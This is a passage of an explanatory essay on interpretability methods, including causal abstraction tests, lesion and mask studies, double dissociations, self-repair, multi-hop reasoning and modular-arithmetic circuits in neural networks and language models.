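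A test that uses a linear map can also give a false positive. Suppose neuron 1 holds S but has no outgoing connections, while neuron 2 already holds the total, which the output copies. An invertible linear map can describe this layer by two coordinates, S and the total minus S. In these coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3), which puts 9 in neuron 1 and 12 in neuron 2, so the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The test succeeds for every possible pair of inputs, although the network never uses the S in neuron 1.

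Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a false match a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They proved that a linear map can always make this connection if the inputs form sufficiently distinct clusters, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. They also found a map for the language model Pythia-1B that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

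Sutter, Yao and colleagues' other example was a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. It came from a benchmark, and it held that language models add two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Rotations couldn't find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates worked much better. They then plotted the model's output across those two coordinates. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but it was moving in a perpendicular direction that shifted the answer by ten. When they tested a genuine variable, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs.

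### New inputs and the network's own use of a variable

Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this themselves and found that their nonlinear maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but failed when the names were new as well. So a powerful map can pass an ordinary test set, drawn from the same pool as the training examples, and still fail on new kinds of input.

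Geiger and colleagues base their answer to the theorem on this requirement. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever any map matches the two, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network's output. But they think a good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by first judging whether each pair matches, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables located with linear maps to help predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

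This rules out maps that have memorised their training examples, but it doesn't help with the two-neuron network above, where the map works for all numbers. In that case, an investigator has to check whether the network uses the variable when it runs normally. Deleting neuron 1 would show that the network doesn't, because the output wouldn't change.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues did the equivalent in Llama. Removing the two directions that seemed to hold the carry lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. The model's accuracy evidently depended little on those two directions, although other parts of a network can sometimes make up for a missing part.

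Geiger and colleagues also suggest, more broadly, that the variables in a map should be "native" to how the system works. They don't define "native" precisely, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks. Until someone defines it, a convincing case that a network computes a variable probably needs a simple map, success on new kinds of input, and a loss of performance when the variable is missing.

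### Starting without a hypothesis

All these tests need someone to propose an algorithm first. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead try to learn the variables from a network's activations. They assume that earlier neurons influence later ones only through a small number of hidden factors, and that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds into no other factor and at least one that depends on no other factor. Under these assumptions, the pattern of connections between neurons and factors determines the factors uniquely, apart from their numbering. The factors' values can still be relabelled, as is always true of intermediate representations when only their effects are visible.

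The method was tested on five small networks that judge whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person might check divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. One of the three learned factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, though irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The networks may have found a shortcut for checking divisibility by 3.

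The researchers had to choose the number of factors themselves, and they have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the network's answer in the expected way. That test matters because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues, identifying a feature uniquely doesn't show that the model computes with it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without needing to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always are and 1 if they are only half the time, as expected by chance. Two networks with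 a score of 1 count as equivalent.

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks to run each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its elements. Networks that ran the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against one another on average, and sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

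On the name-completion task, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one set of components and that Pythia models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. But making the variants requires knowing which components the task doesn't depend on, so researchers must first partly interpret both models.

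## What removing parts shows about modules

The fairest test of whether lesions can reveal modules is to try them on a machine whose modules engineers already know, because researchers can then check their conclusions.

### Removing transistors from a known machine

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, removed parts from a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The chip's design is well documented. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch the other parts on and off. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up its circuits. The researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

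Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, that is a double dissociation. A neuroscientist who got the same result from two brain areas might conclude that each game has its own module.

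The chip has no such modules. Each transistor does a small job in a circuit such as an adder, which any program can use. One transistor might handle a carry that occurs only when the chip adds large numbers. Without it, Donkey Kong would fail to start if it adds large numbers during startup, while Space Invaders would still start if its numbers are small. The transistor does the same job whichever game is running, and nobody could predict from these results whether a fourth game would need it. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may be used in operations that none of the three games performs at startup.

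A game is a poor test of any one part because it uses many parts at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. If one program only adds and another only moves numbers between registers, a fault in the adder should stop the first but not the second, which would at least link the broken part to addition. They also note that removing a much larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour. But they don't count that as understanding, since knowing where a function happens doesn't explain how it works.

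### Double dissociations without separate modules

Even with better tasks, a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced one in an artificial network that had no separate module for either task. Hans-Lukas Teuber, the psychologist who introduced the term in 1955, had thought that such a result could supply "conclusive proof" that a brain area has a specific function.

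Some people with brain damage have much more trouble reading abstract words, such as "plan", than concrete words, such as "cup", and others have the opposite problem. Bullinaria gives the scores of two such patients in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones.

Plaut's network read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. Letter units sent signals to 10 hidden units, which sent signals to 98 units for features of meaning. These meaning units exchanged signals with 10 clean-up units, which pushed a garbled pattern towards the nearest learned meaning. Both kinds of word used all of these connections.

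In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes a network in which removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired performance on abstract words and did much less harm to performance on concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units had the opposite effect. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, and their features tended to occur together, so the clean-up units became better at restoring concrete words. When damage near the letters garbled a word, the clean-up units could often restore it if it was concrete, but not if it was abstract. Removing connections to the clean-up units did more harm to concrete words because abstract words had never received much help from those units.

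Bullinaria replies that the two sets of connections have different functions, since one produces an initial estimate of the meaning and the other refines it. In his view, Plaut's result depends partly on how people define a module. This seems partly right, because the double dissociation did show that the network wasn't uniform. But someone who inferred one module for concrete words and another for abstract words would still have been wrong.

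A simpler network gives some support to Plaut. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, connected letters directly to features of meaning, and the features to one another, with no hidden or clean-up units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections among features produced only concrete deficits. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but in some copies it hurt concrete words more, so damage to the same set of connections could produce opposite deficits. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because a copy counted towards the double dissociation even if its two scores differed only slightly, and random damage will almost always put a few copies on each side.

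### How often chance produces the pattern

Plunkett and Bandelow set a stricter standard in a study that Davies describes. Their network formed plurals and past tenses, with the same connections handling regular verbs like "walk" and irregular ones like "go". They damaged it in 13,720 different ways, each time removing a random 1% of its connections. They called an ability intact if it kept at least 95% of its original accuracy and impaired if it kept at most 50%. In 126 of the damaged networks, regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired. Exactly one network showed the reverse. The chance that two damaged networks picked at random would form this double dissociation is therefore

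2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 0.0000013

or about 1.3 in a million. But neuropsychologists don't pick patients at random. They write up the striking cases, and anyone who searched all 13,720 networks would have found the pair. Plaut had a related worry about studies of single patients, because lesions of the same size and kind had varied effects on his network.

Davies accepts that shared machinery can produce double dissociations, but he denies that neuropsychology ever depended on their being proof. He thinks that they count in the way that other scientific evidence does, by making some explanations more likely than others. According to Bayes' theorem,

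new odds of separate modules = old odds × P(result if separate) / P(result if shared)

where P stands for probability. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that shared machinery is four times as likely as separate modules. If separate modules would produce the double dissociation 20 times as often, the odds become 5 to 1 in their favour. If they would produce it only twice as often, shared machinery is still twice as likely. Simulations like Plunkett and Bandelow's matter because they help to estimate these probabilities. Davies also argues that a double dissociation carries more weight when the two patients have damage in different places.

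Some pairs of opposite deficits are not evidence for separate modules, because damage to a single system can produce both. Suppose two tasks depend on the same system, but performance on task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Mild damage then impairs task 2 more, and severe damage can impair task 1 more.

| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
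| A, with mild damage | 90% | 60% |
| B, with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

A and B each do best on a different task, but A outscores B on both because A has less damage. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore looks for a crossover, in which A does better than B on task 1 and B does better than A on task 2. The two patients with reading problems show this pattern. CAV read more of the abstract words than PW (55% against 13%), and PW read more of the concrete words than CAV (67% against 36%). Different amounts of damage to one shared resource can't explain this result if more damage never improves performance.

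Small networks can also be misleading. If a network has few hidden units, one of them may carry so much of the signal that it acts as a module, and losing it can impair almost anything. In Bullinaria's work with Nick Chater, these apparent double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew. Only single dissociations remained, with regular items surviving more damage than irregular ones. Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as a task needs, which few early models did. But he notes that frequent practice also protects an item from damage, so even a large network without modules can show a real double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

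### When other parts compensate

Neuropsychologists usually assume that brain damage removes components but doesn't add new ones. Even if they are right, a patient may find another way to do a task with the components that remain. The missing component then looks unimportant, although the healthy brain relied on it.

Language models can compensate for damage without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, which moves information between words, another made up for part of the loss. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences units and so encourages a network to develop backups.

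*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head, one of the units in an attention layer, is disabled. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output on other text and recorded the change in the model's score for the correct next word. If a head directly adds 2 points to that score, replacing its output with something uninformative should lower the score by about 2 points when nothing compensates. If the score drops by only 0.5, other parts have made up 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

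Brains have similar resilience. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* that damage to one side often has little or no effect, while damage to both sides can be catastrophic even when the total damage is the same. They found the same contrast in an artificial network. An investigator who lesioned one side at a time might therefore conclude that neither side mattered. Removing parts in pairs would expose the mistake, but even the game processor's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs.

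An ability that fails after a part is removed is therefore better evidence than one that survives. This is equally true whether researchers ablate neurons to find those behind a particular ability in a large language model or ablate a subspace, a set of directions in the joint activity of many neurons.

### Learning which weights to remove

Instead of removing parts one by one, an investigator can train a mask that picks out a whole set of weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used masks that contain a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. Finding one takes six steps:

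1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, such as addition in a network that both adds and multiplies.
3. Give every weight an adjustable score that sets its probability of being kept. At the start, this probability is 0.9.
4. For each batch of examples of the subtask, draw a 1 or a 0 for every weight according to its probability, and multiply the weight by it.
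5. Adjust the scores, but not the weights, to reduce the error on the subtask plus a penalty, which is a constant α times the sum of the scores. The penalty pushes every score down, so a weight tends to survive only if losing it would raise the error.
6. When the scores settle, keep each weight whose probability is above one half.

Training relies on small changes, but a mask value can only be 0 or 1, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve that approximates the jump between them. The mask excludes fractions because they would let training rescale the weights and so build a function that the network didn't have. Using only ones and zeros makes this harder but not impossible, since choosing among thousands of weights is itself a kind of training. A mask can therefore give misleading results in the same way as a powerful probe.

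The researchers also inverted each mask, which removes the weights it had kept and restores the rest. Suppose addition uses weights 1, 2 and 3, and multiplication uses weights 3, 4 and 5. Inverting the addition mask leaves weights 4 and 5, and multiplication fails because it also needs weight 3. If multiplication had still worked, that would have been good evidence that it didn't need any of the addition weights. Its failure shows that the two operations share some weights but doesn't show how many.

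### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. One network was feedforward, meaning that signals pass through it once from input to output. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next.

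In both networks, addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle, where they were partly separate. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. With only its addition weights, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers when instructed to multiply. The LSTM tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests its two operations were more entangled.

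In the next experiment, the networks were given a, b, c and d and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. An engineer would write one addition routine and call it twice. The table shows accuracy after the researchers removed the weights that a mask had picked out for one of the sums, where guessing would score 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
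|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Each network had learned addition twice. The feedforward network could not have used one set of weights for both sums at once, so the researchers gave it one pair of numbers at a time. The LSTM could also have reused the same weights at different time steps, but it kept two copies even when it received the pairs one after the other.

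The table shows a textbook double dissociation, even though the two tasks differ only in where the numbers enter and leave. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks use separate parts even when those parts compute the same thing. Csordás and colleagues distinguish specialisation, in which different functions use different weights, from reuse, in which a function uses the same weights whenever the network performs it. Their networks showed a fair amount of specialisation and hardly any reuse.

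### Why reuse is hard

Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of routing information to a shared subroutine. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring c and d to where a and b normally arrive, in the same format, and then send the answer to a different output. A function call in a program does this routing automatically, but an ordinary network can move numbers only by multiplying them by weights, which usually changes their format. Moving them unchanged requires a special pattern of weights, which they found that networks rarely learned. A second adder next to the second pair of inputs seems easier to learn.

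They offer this only as a possible explanation, and another of their experiments suggests that spare capacity matters too. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then to recognise the same digits with the pixels scrambled in a series of different ways, each fixed for one task. They froze the weights that each task had used and supplied a new first layer for the next, which could unscramble the digits and pass them to the existing later layers. Even so, the network shared few weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones. It shared more in the later layers when previously used weights started with a much higher chance of being selected. Ordinary training does little to discourage a network from relearning a function while it has spare weights.

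The lack of reuse may also make it harder to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The researchers tested this with SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to turn into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained networks on all kinds of command, so the weights could handle every combination. They then trained masks on a restricted set in which, for example, "jump" never appeared with other words. The weights that the masks kept did much worse on the missing combinations. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights that produce "JUMP". If the network had used one general rule for "twice", the restricted set should have been enough to preserve it, so the networks seem to have used extra weights for particular combinations.

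### Subroutines that serve a single answer

Adding and multiplying are separate tasks with separate answers, but in *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subroutines that contribute to the same answer. In their main example, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick the one that breaks this rule. It could check "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the results, or it could learn a single template for the whole arrangement.

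The researchers looked for an "inside" subroutine by training a mask on a version of the task where only "inside" mattered. They then tested the weights the mask kept, called the subnetwork, on two sets of puzzles. In one set, the odd image showed shapes that touched but were not inside one another, so only "inside" could give the answer. In the other, the shapes were inside one another but not touching, so the answer depended on "contact" alone. The researchers also inverted the mask to remove the subnetwork and tested the ablated network on the same puzzles.

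The score is the accuracy on the "inside" puzzles minus the accuracy on the "contact" puzzles. Guessing gives 25% on either set. Suppose the subnetwork gets 95% on "inside" and 30% on "contact", while the ablated network gets 35% and 90%. Their scores are then +65 and −55 points, as we would expect if "inside" has its own removable set of weights. If the network had learned only a combined template, both scores should be close to zero.

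Lepori and colleagues tested three image rules, made by pairing "inside", "contact" and the number of shapes. They also gave the small language model BERT-Small sentences and made it find the one that broke a rule of singular and plural agreement. The results varied by architecture:

- **ResNet-50**, a convolutional image network, mostly showed the expected pattern, with both subroutines separable in some cases.
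- **Wide ResNet-50**, a version with more units per layer, gave largely the same results.
- **A vision transformer** never reached 90% accuracy on any of the rules, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.
- **BERT-Small** also showed the pattern, but less consistently when it had no earlier training.

The clearest exception was ResNet-50 on the rule that combined number and contact. Contact had a small, removable set of weights, but the network seemed to compute number more diffusely. The researchers also searched for masks in networks with random weights, to check whether the search itself was creating the subroutines. Three of the patterns in the trained networks, including the weak result on number and contact, did not differ significantly from those in the random networks. The other patterns did differ, which is good evidence that training had produced those subroutines.

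Pretraining BERT-Small on ordinary text made its subroutines more consistently modular and made the results of the mask search vary less between runs. Pretraining ResNet-50 on the puzzle images had no such benefit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the two networks differed in design and in the kind of pretraining.

These findings are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, because a network can give "inside" and "contact" separate weights without reusing either elsewhere. Lepori and colleagues didn't test for reuse. The subroutines they studied also run in parallel, each checking one condition before the network combines the results, which makes them easier to separate by ablation than two sequential steps.

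### Later evidence on reuse

Both studies are early, and both used small networks. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) applied masks to a transformer with about 58 million parameters that had learned ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it and echoing its last symbol. Their masks removed activations instead of weights, replacing each one with its average value. Jonas and Kording had recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Mondorf and colleagues did this first, using networks they had built from known programs, and their method recovered every relevant neuron.

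They called the surviving activations for each operation its circuit. The copy circuit was the smallest, and most of it lay inside the others. The circuits for echoing a string, repeating it and swapping its ends could also copy, but the copy circuit could not perform any of those operations. This looks more like reuse than anything in the double-addition experiment. But the string operations all had the same inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues had found that sharing depends more on having the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are. Overlap can also be a poor guide to function. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared more activations than most pairs, yet did relatively badly on one another's tasks.

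Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo a string, but the two together did so with 78% accuracy. The complete model could already do this more than 95% of the time, so restoring enough of it would eventually bring the ability back. Replacing activations with zero instead of their average led to noticeably different circuits, even when both kinds performed well, so which parts seem necessary depends partly on what replaces the others.

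Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, tested reuse more directly. They trained one network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. They then removed each weight separately, rather than learning masks, and measured the change in each of the five answers. For each answer, they kept roughly the most influential quarter of the weights. Each set preserved its own function much better than the other functions. The separation was clearest in the later layers, while more of the computation in the early layers was shared between functions.

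Shi and colleagues then used the set for addition to compute a + b, and fed the result, along with a, into the set for multiplication. This produced a(a + b) without any retraining, and with the stronger penalties it did so at least as accurately as the complete network. Computing a² and ab separately and then adding them worked almost as well. The weights for addition and multiplication can therefore be combined to do this calculation, even though the network hadn't been using them that way. But the researchers chose the route themselves and converted each intermediate result back into the zeros and ones that the network takes as input. Csordás and colleagues think this routing is the part that is hard for networks to learn.

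## Whether trained networks take the expected steps within one task

Shi and colleagues had to carry the result of one subroutine to the next themselves, but some language models do this without help. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any working. A person would get 21, double it to 42 and add 7. The researchers read the model's activity layer by layer and found the same numbers in the same order. The number 21 ranked highest about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8% further on, and 49 only in the final layers. By replacing activations, they confirmed that the calculation depended on those layers.

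Few other tasks give such a tidy match, and even 36 + 59 turns out to work differently from the method taught in schools.

### The unspoken middle step

The researchers found these numbers with the Jacobian lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens has a direction in each layer's activations. Shifting the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to output the word, immediately or later. They calculated these directions by averaging over a thousand samples of general text. A word scores highly if the current activations point along its direction.

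They also used the lens to intervene. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" scores highly in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model answered 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new middle step became the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The main danger of a trained map is that it can learn the answers itself. This test avoids that because the lens was derived from general text, not from these questions.

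Exchanging the middle step (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer (such as "8" for "6"), so the models seem to use the middle step before they have an answer. If the "spider" direction contained a little of "8" and the exchange had inserted the answer directly, both exchanges should have worked at the same depth. The failed trials are harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its answer another way or the lens may have missed part of what the model represents.

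A network can use both an intermediate step and a shortcut to reach the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the older Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the model's neurons with features, units that mostly respond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features led to the answer. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but a shortcut that bypassed Texas also contributed.

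They then tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" did the reverse. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model output "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for two separable steps in this example, but they don't show how common such steps are. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

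An intermediate step is more useful if several later processes can use it. When researchers using the Jacobian lens swapped "France" for "China", that one change altered the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such functions, swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. This is some evidence of reuse, which Csordás and colleagues hardly ever found in their small networks.

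A model can also represent a quantity but use it for only some tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activity. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" equally often in both cases, so reading the lens alone would have wrongly suggested that both tasks depended on it.

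### When models know both facts and still fail

*ImplicitHop* (2026) measured how often DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combine facts correctly with reasoning switched off, so that they had to answer without first writing out any steps. The models knew every fact in the questions, but they combined two facts from memory correctly only 37–64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time.

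The models did better when the prompt supplied the facts. With invented names and 16 decoy chains, they followed chains of up to three facts at least 94% of the time. At six facts, Kimi succeeded 29% of the time and the other two were at chance. The layout of the facts also matters. On artificial graphs, the models named a neighbour of the starting point 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Another 12 models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. People who use these models with reasoning switched on may not notice the problem, because the model can write "Texas" before it has to name the capital.

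These scores measure behaviour and don't show why the models fail. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies of models' internal activity found that a model often retrieves the middle item correctly but its later layers don't use it.

*Back Attention* (2025) traces some failures to timing. A transformer's knowledge is spread over its layers, and each layer can use only information that has already reached it. If "Texas" reaches the end of the Dallas question at layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 can use it to look up the capital. That is too late if the relevant knowledge is in earlier layers. In the failures the researchers examined, the model therefore favoured the middle item over the answer, so it would output "Texas" instead of "Austin".

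A network can also represent the middle item in the wrong format. It might learn that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, yet represent Texas as an answer differently from Texas as part of a question. It would then get both facts right but be unable to chain them. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found this problem in transformers trained on artificial facts. Adding training examples that map each middle item to itself allowed the networks to combine facts in new ways. This fits the suggestion by Csordás and colleagues that the need for inputs in the right format is why networks rarely reuse a subroutine. But a one-layer network still learned a shortcut rather than two successive steps, so success on new combinations doesn't prove that a network takes the expected steps.

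Transformers can learn to chain facts reliably in at least some settings. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave large language models prompts containing the two facts needed for an answer along with irrelevant ones, and found that the models tended to guess at random. They then trained a three-layer transformer on artificial problems of this kind. It also guessed among the candidates for a long time, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%.

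### Whether later layers build on earlier results

If a calculation has several steps that depend on one another, a transformer has to carry them out in successive layers, so problems with more steps should use more of the network's depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the depth models used depended on neither the difficulty of a problem nor its number of steps. In arithmetic, later operations didn't use deeper layers than earlier ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the models weren't composing results. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers, since their layers best matched those at the same relative depth in shallower models.

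*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives a different account, in which early layers mostly favour common words as guesses when the model has little information about the context, and later layers replace them with words that fit. The researchers supported their readings by replacing activations and stopping the computation early. A model could improve a guess in this way without computing a middle step such as "Texas".

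These findings are hard to reconcile with the appearance of 21, 42 and 49 in order in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is a newer model and may compose more than its predecessors did, or the arithmetic example may be unusual, since it is a single expression, while the negative result concerns general trends. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether the steps of a factual question line up with successive layers. The order in which quantities become readable doesn't settle the order of the steps, because the model may use a quantity before a probe or lens can detect it. Interventions at different depths, like those that replaced "spider" and "8", give better evidence.

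### Ordinary addition

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, rather than adding the ones digits, carrying 1 and then adding the tens digits, as a person does on paper. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". Another group computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, much as if the model had memorised a table of one-digit sums. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

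This method doesn't need a carry, but the estimate has to be within 5 of the true answer. If the estimate were 89, the model would answer 85 instead of the correct 95, because 85 is closer to 89, and it would be wrong by exactly ten. A method without a carry also fits the test in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the directions that seemed to hold a carry barely changed accuracy.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. They suggest that models learn to explain addition by imitating explanations in their training text, separately from learning to add. A model's explanation of how it got an answer is therefore weak evidence about its internal steps.

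The tracing is observational, but the researchers also intervened on the model's table of one-digit sums. The feature for 6 + 9 was active even in text with no explicit addition, such as tables of astronomical observations and lists of academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, which was 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, whose sum ends in 8, changed the prediction to 1998. The model evidently used the same table for several purposes.

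The model could also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", by default, the features for 4 + 5 made the model more likely to output 9. When other features indicated that the calculation had further steps, the same features instead passed the 9 on to the multiplication.

Describing addition as estimating the size and finding the last digit may oversimplify what language models do. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises evidence that they do arithmetic with collections of neurons that each follow a narrow rule of thumb, instead of one coherent algorithm. As a made-up example, one neuron might boost answers in the nineties, another multiples of 5 and a third odd numbers. No single rule is enough to solve 36 + 59, but 95 is the only number that fits all three. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026)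 makes a similar claim about comparing measurements.

The expected steps are easier to find at a coarser level. According to the summary of the evidence on heuristic neurons, Cheng and colleagues found that models solving word problems first represented which operation the problem called for and only then carried it out. A model can thus choose a calculation before performing it, even if it performs the calculation with a jumble of heuristics.

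### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock face that number is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. A person would probably add 8 and 6 to get 14, then subtract 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer used trigonometry instead. It placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network can't add angles directly, because it represents each one by its cosine and sine. It relies on two identities:

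cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 8 and 6, the first gives (−0.5) × (−1) − (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87) × (−1) + (−0.5) × 0 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. Because positions on the circle repeat every 12 steps, the network can get 2 without computing 14 and subtracting 12.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the result. On one circle, the neighbours of the correct answer score almost as highly as the answer itself. On a second circle, where each hour is 150° instead of 30°, those neighbours score much lower.

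| Possible answer to 8 + 6 | Score on the first circle | Total for both circles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −2 |

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed worked with remainders after division by 113 and used five circles. Its weights and activations closely followed the trigonometric pattern. Ablation supported this interpretation, since removing the five circles' frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other frequencies slightly improved it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures used the same identities.

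### Clocks and pizzas

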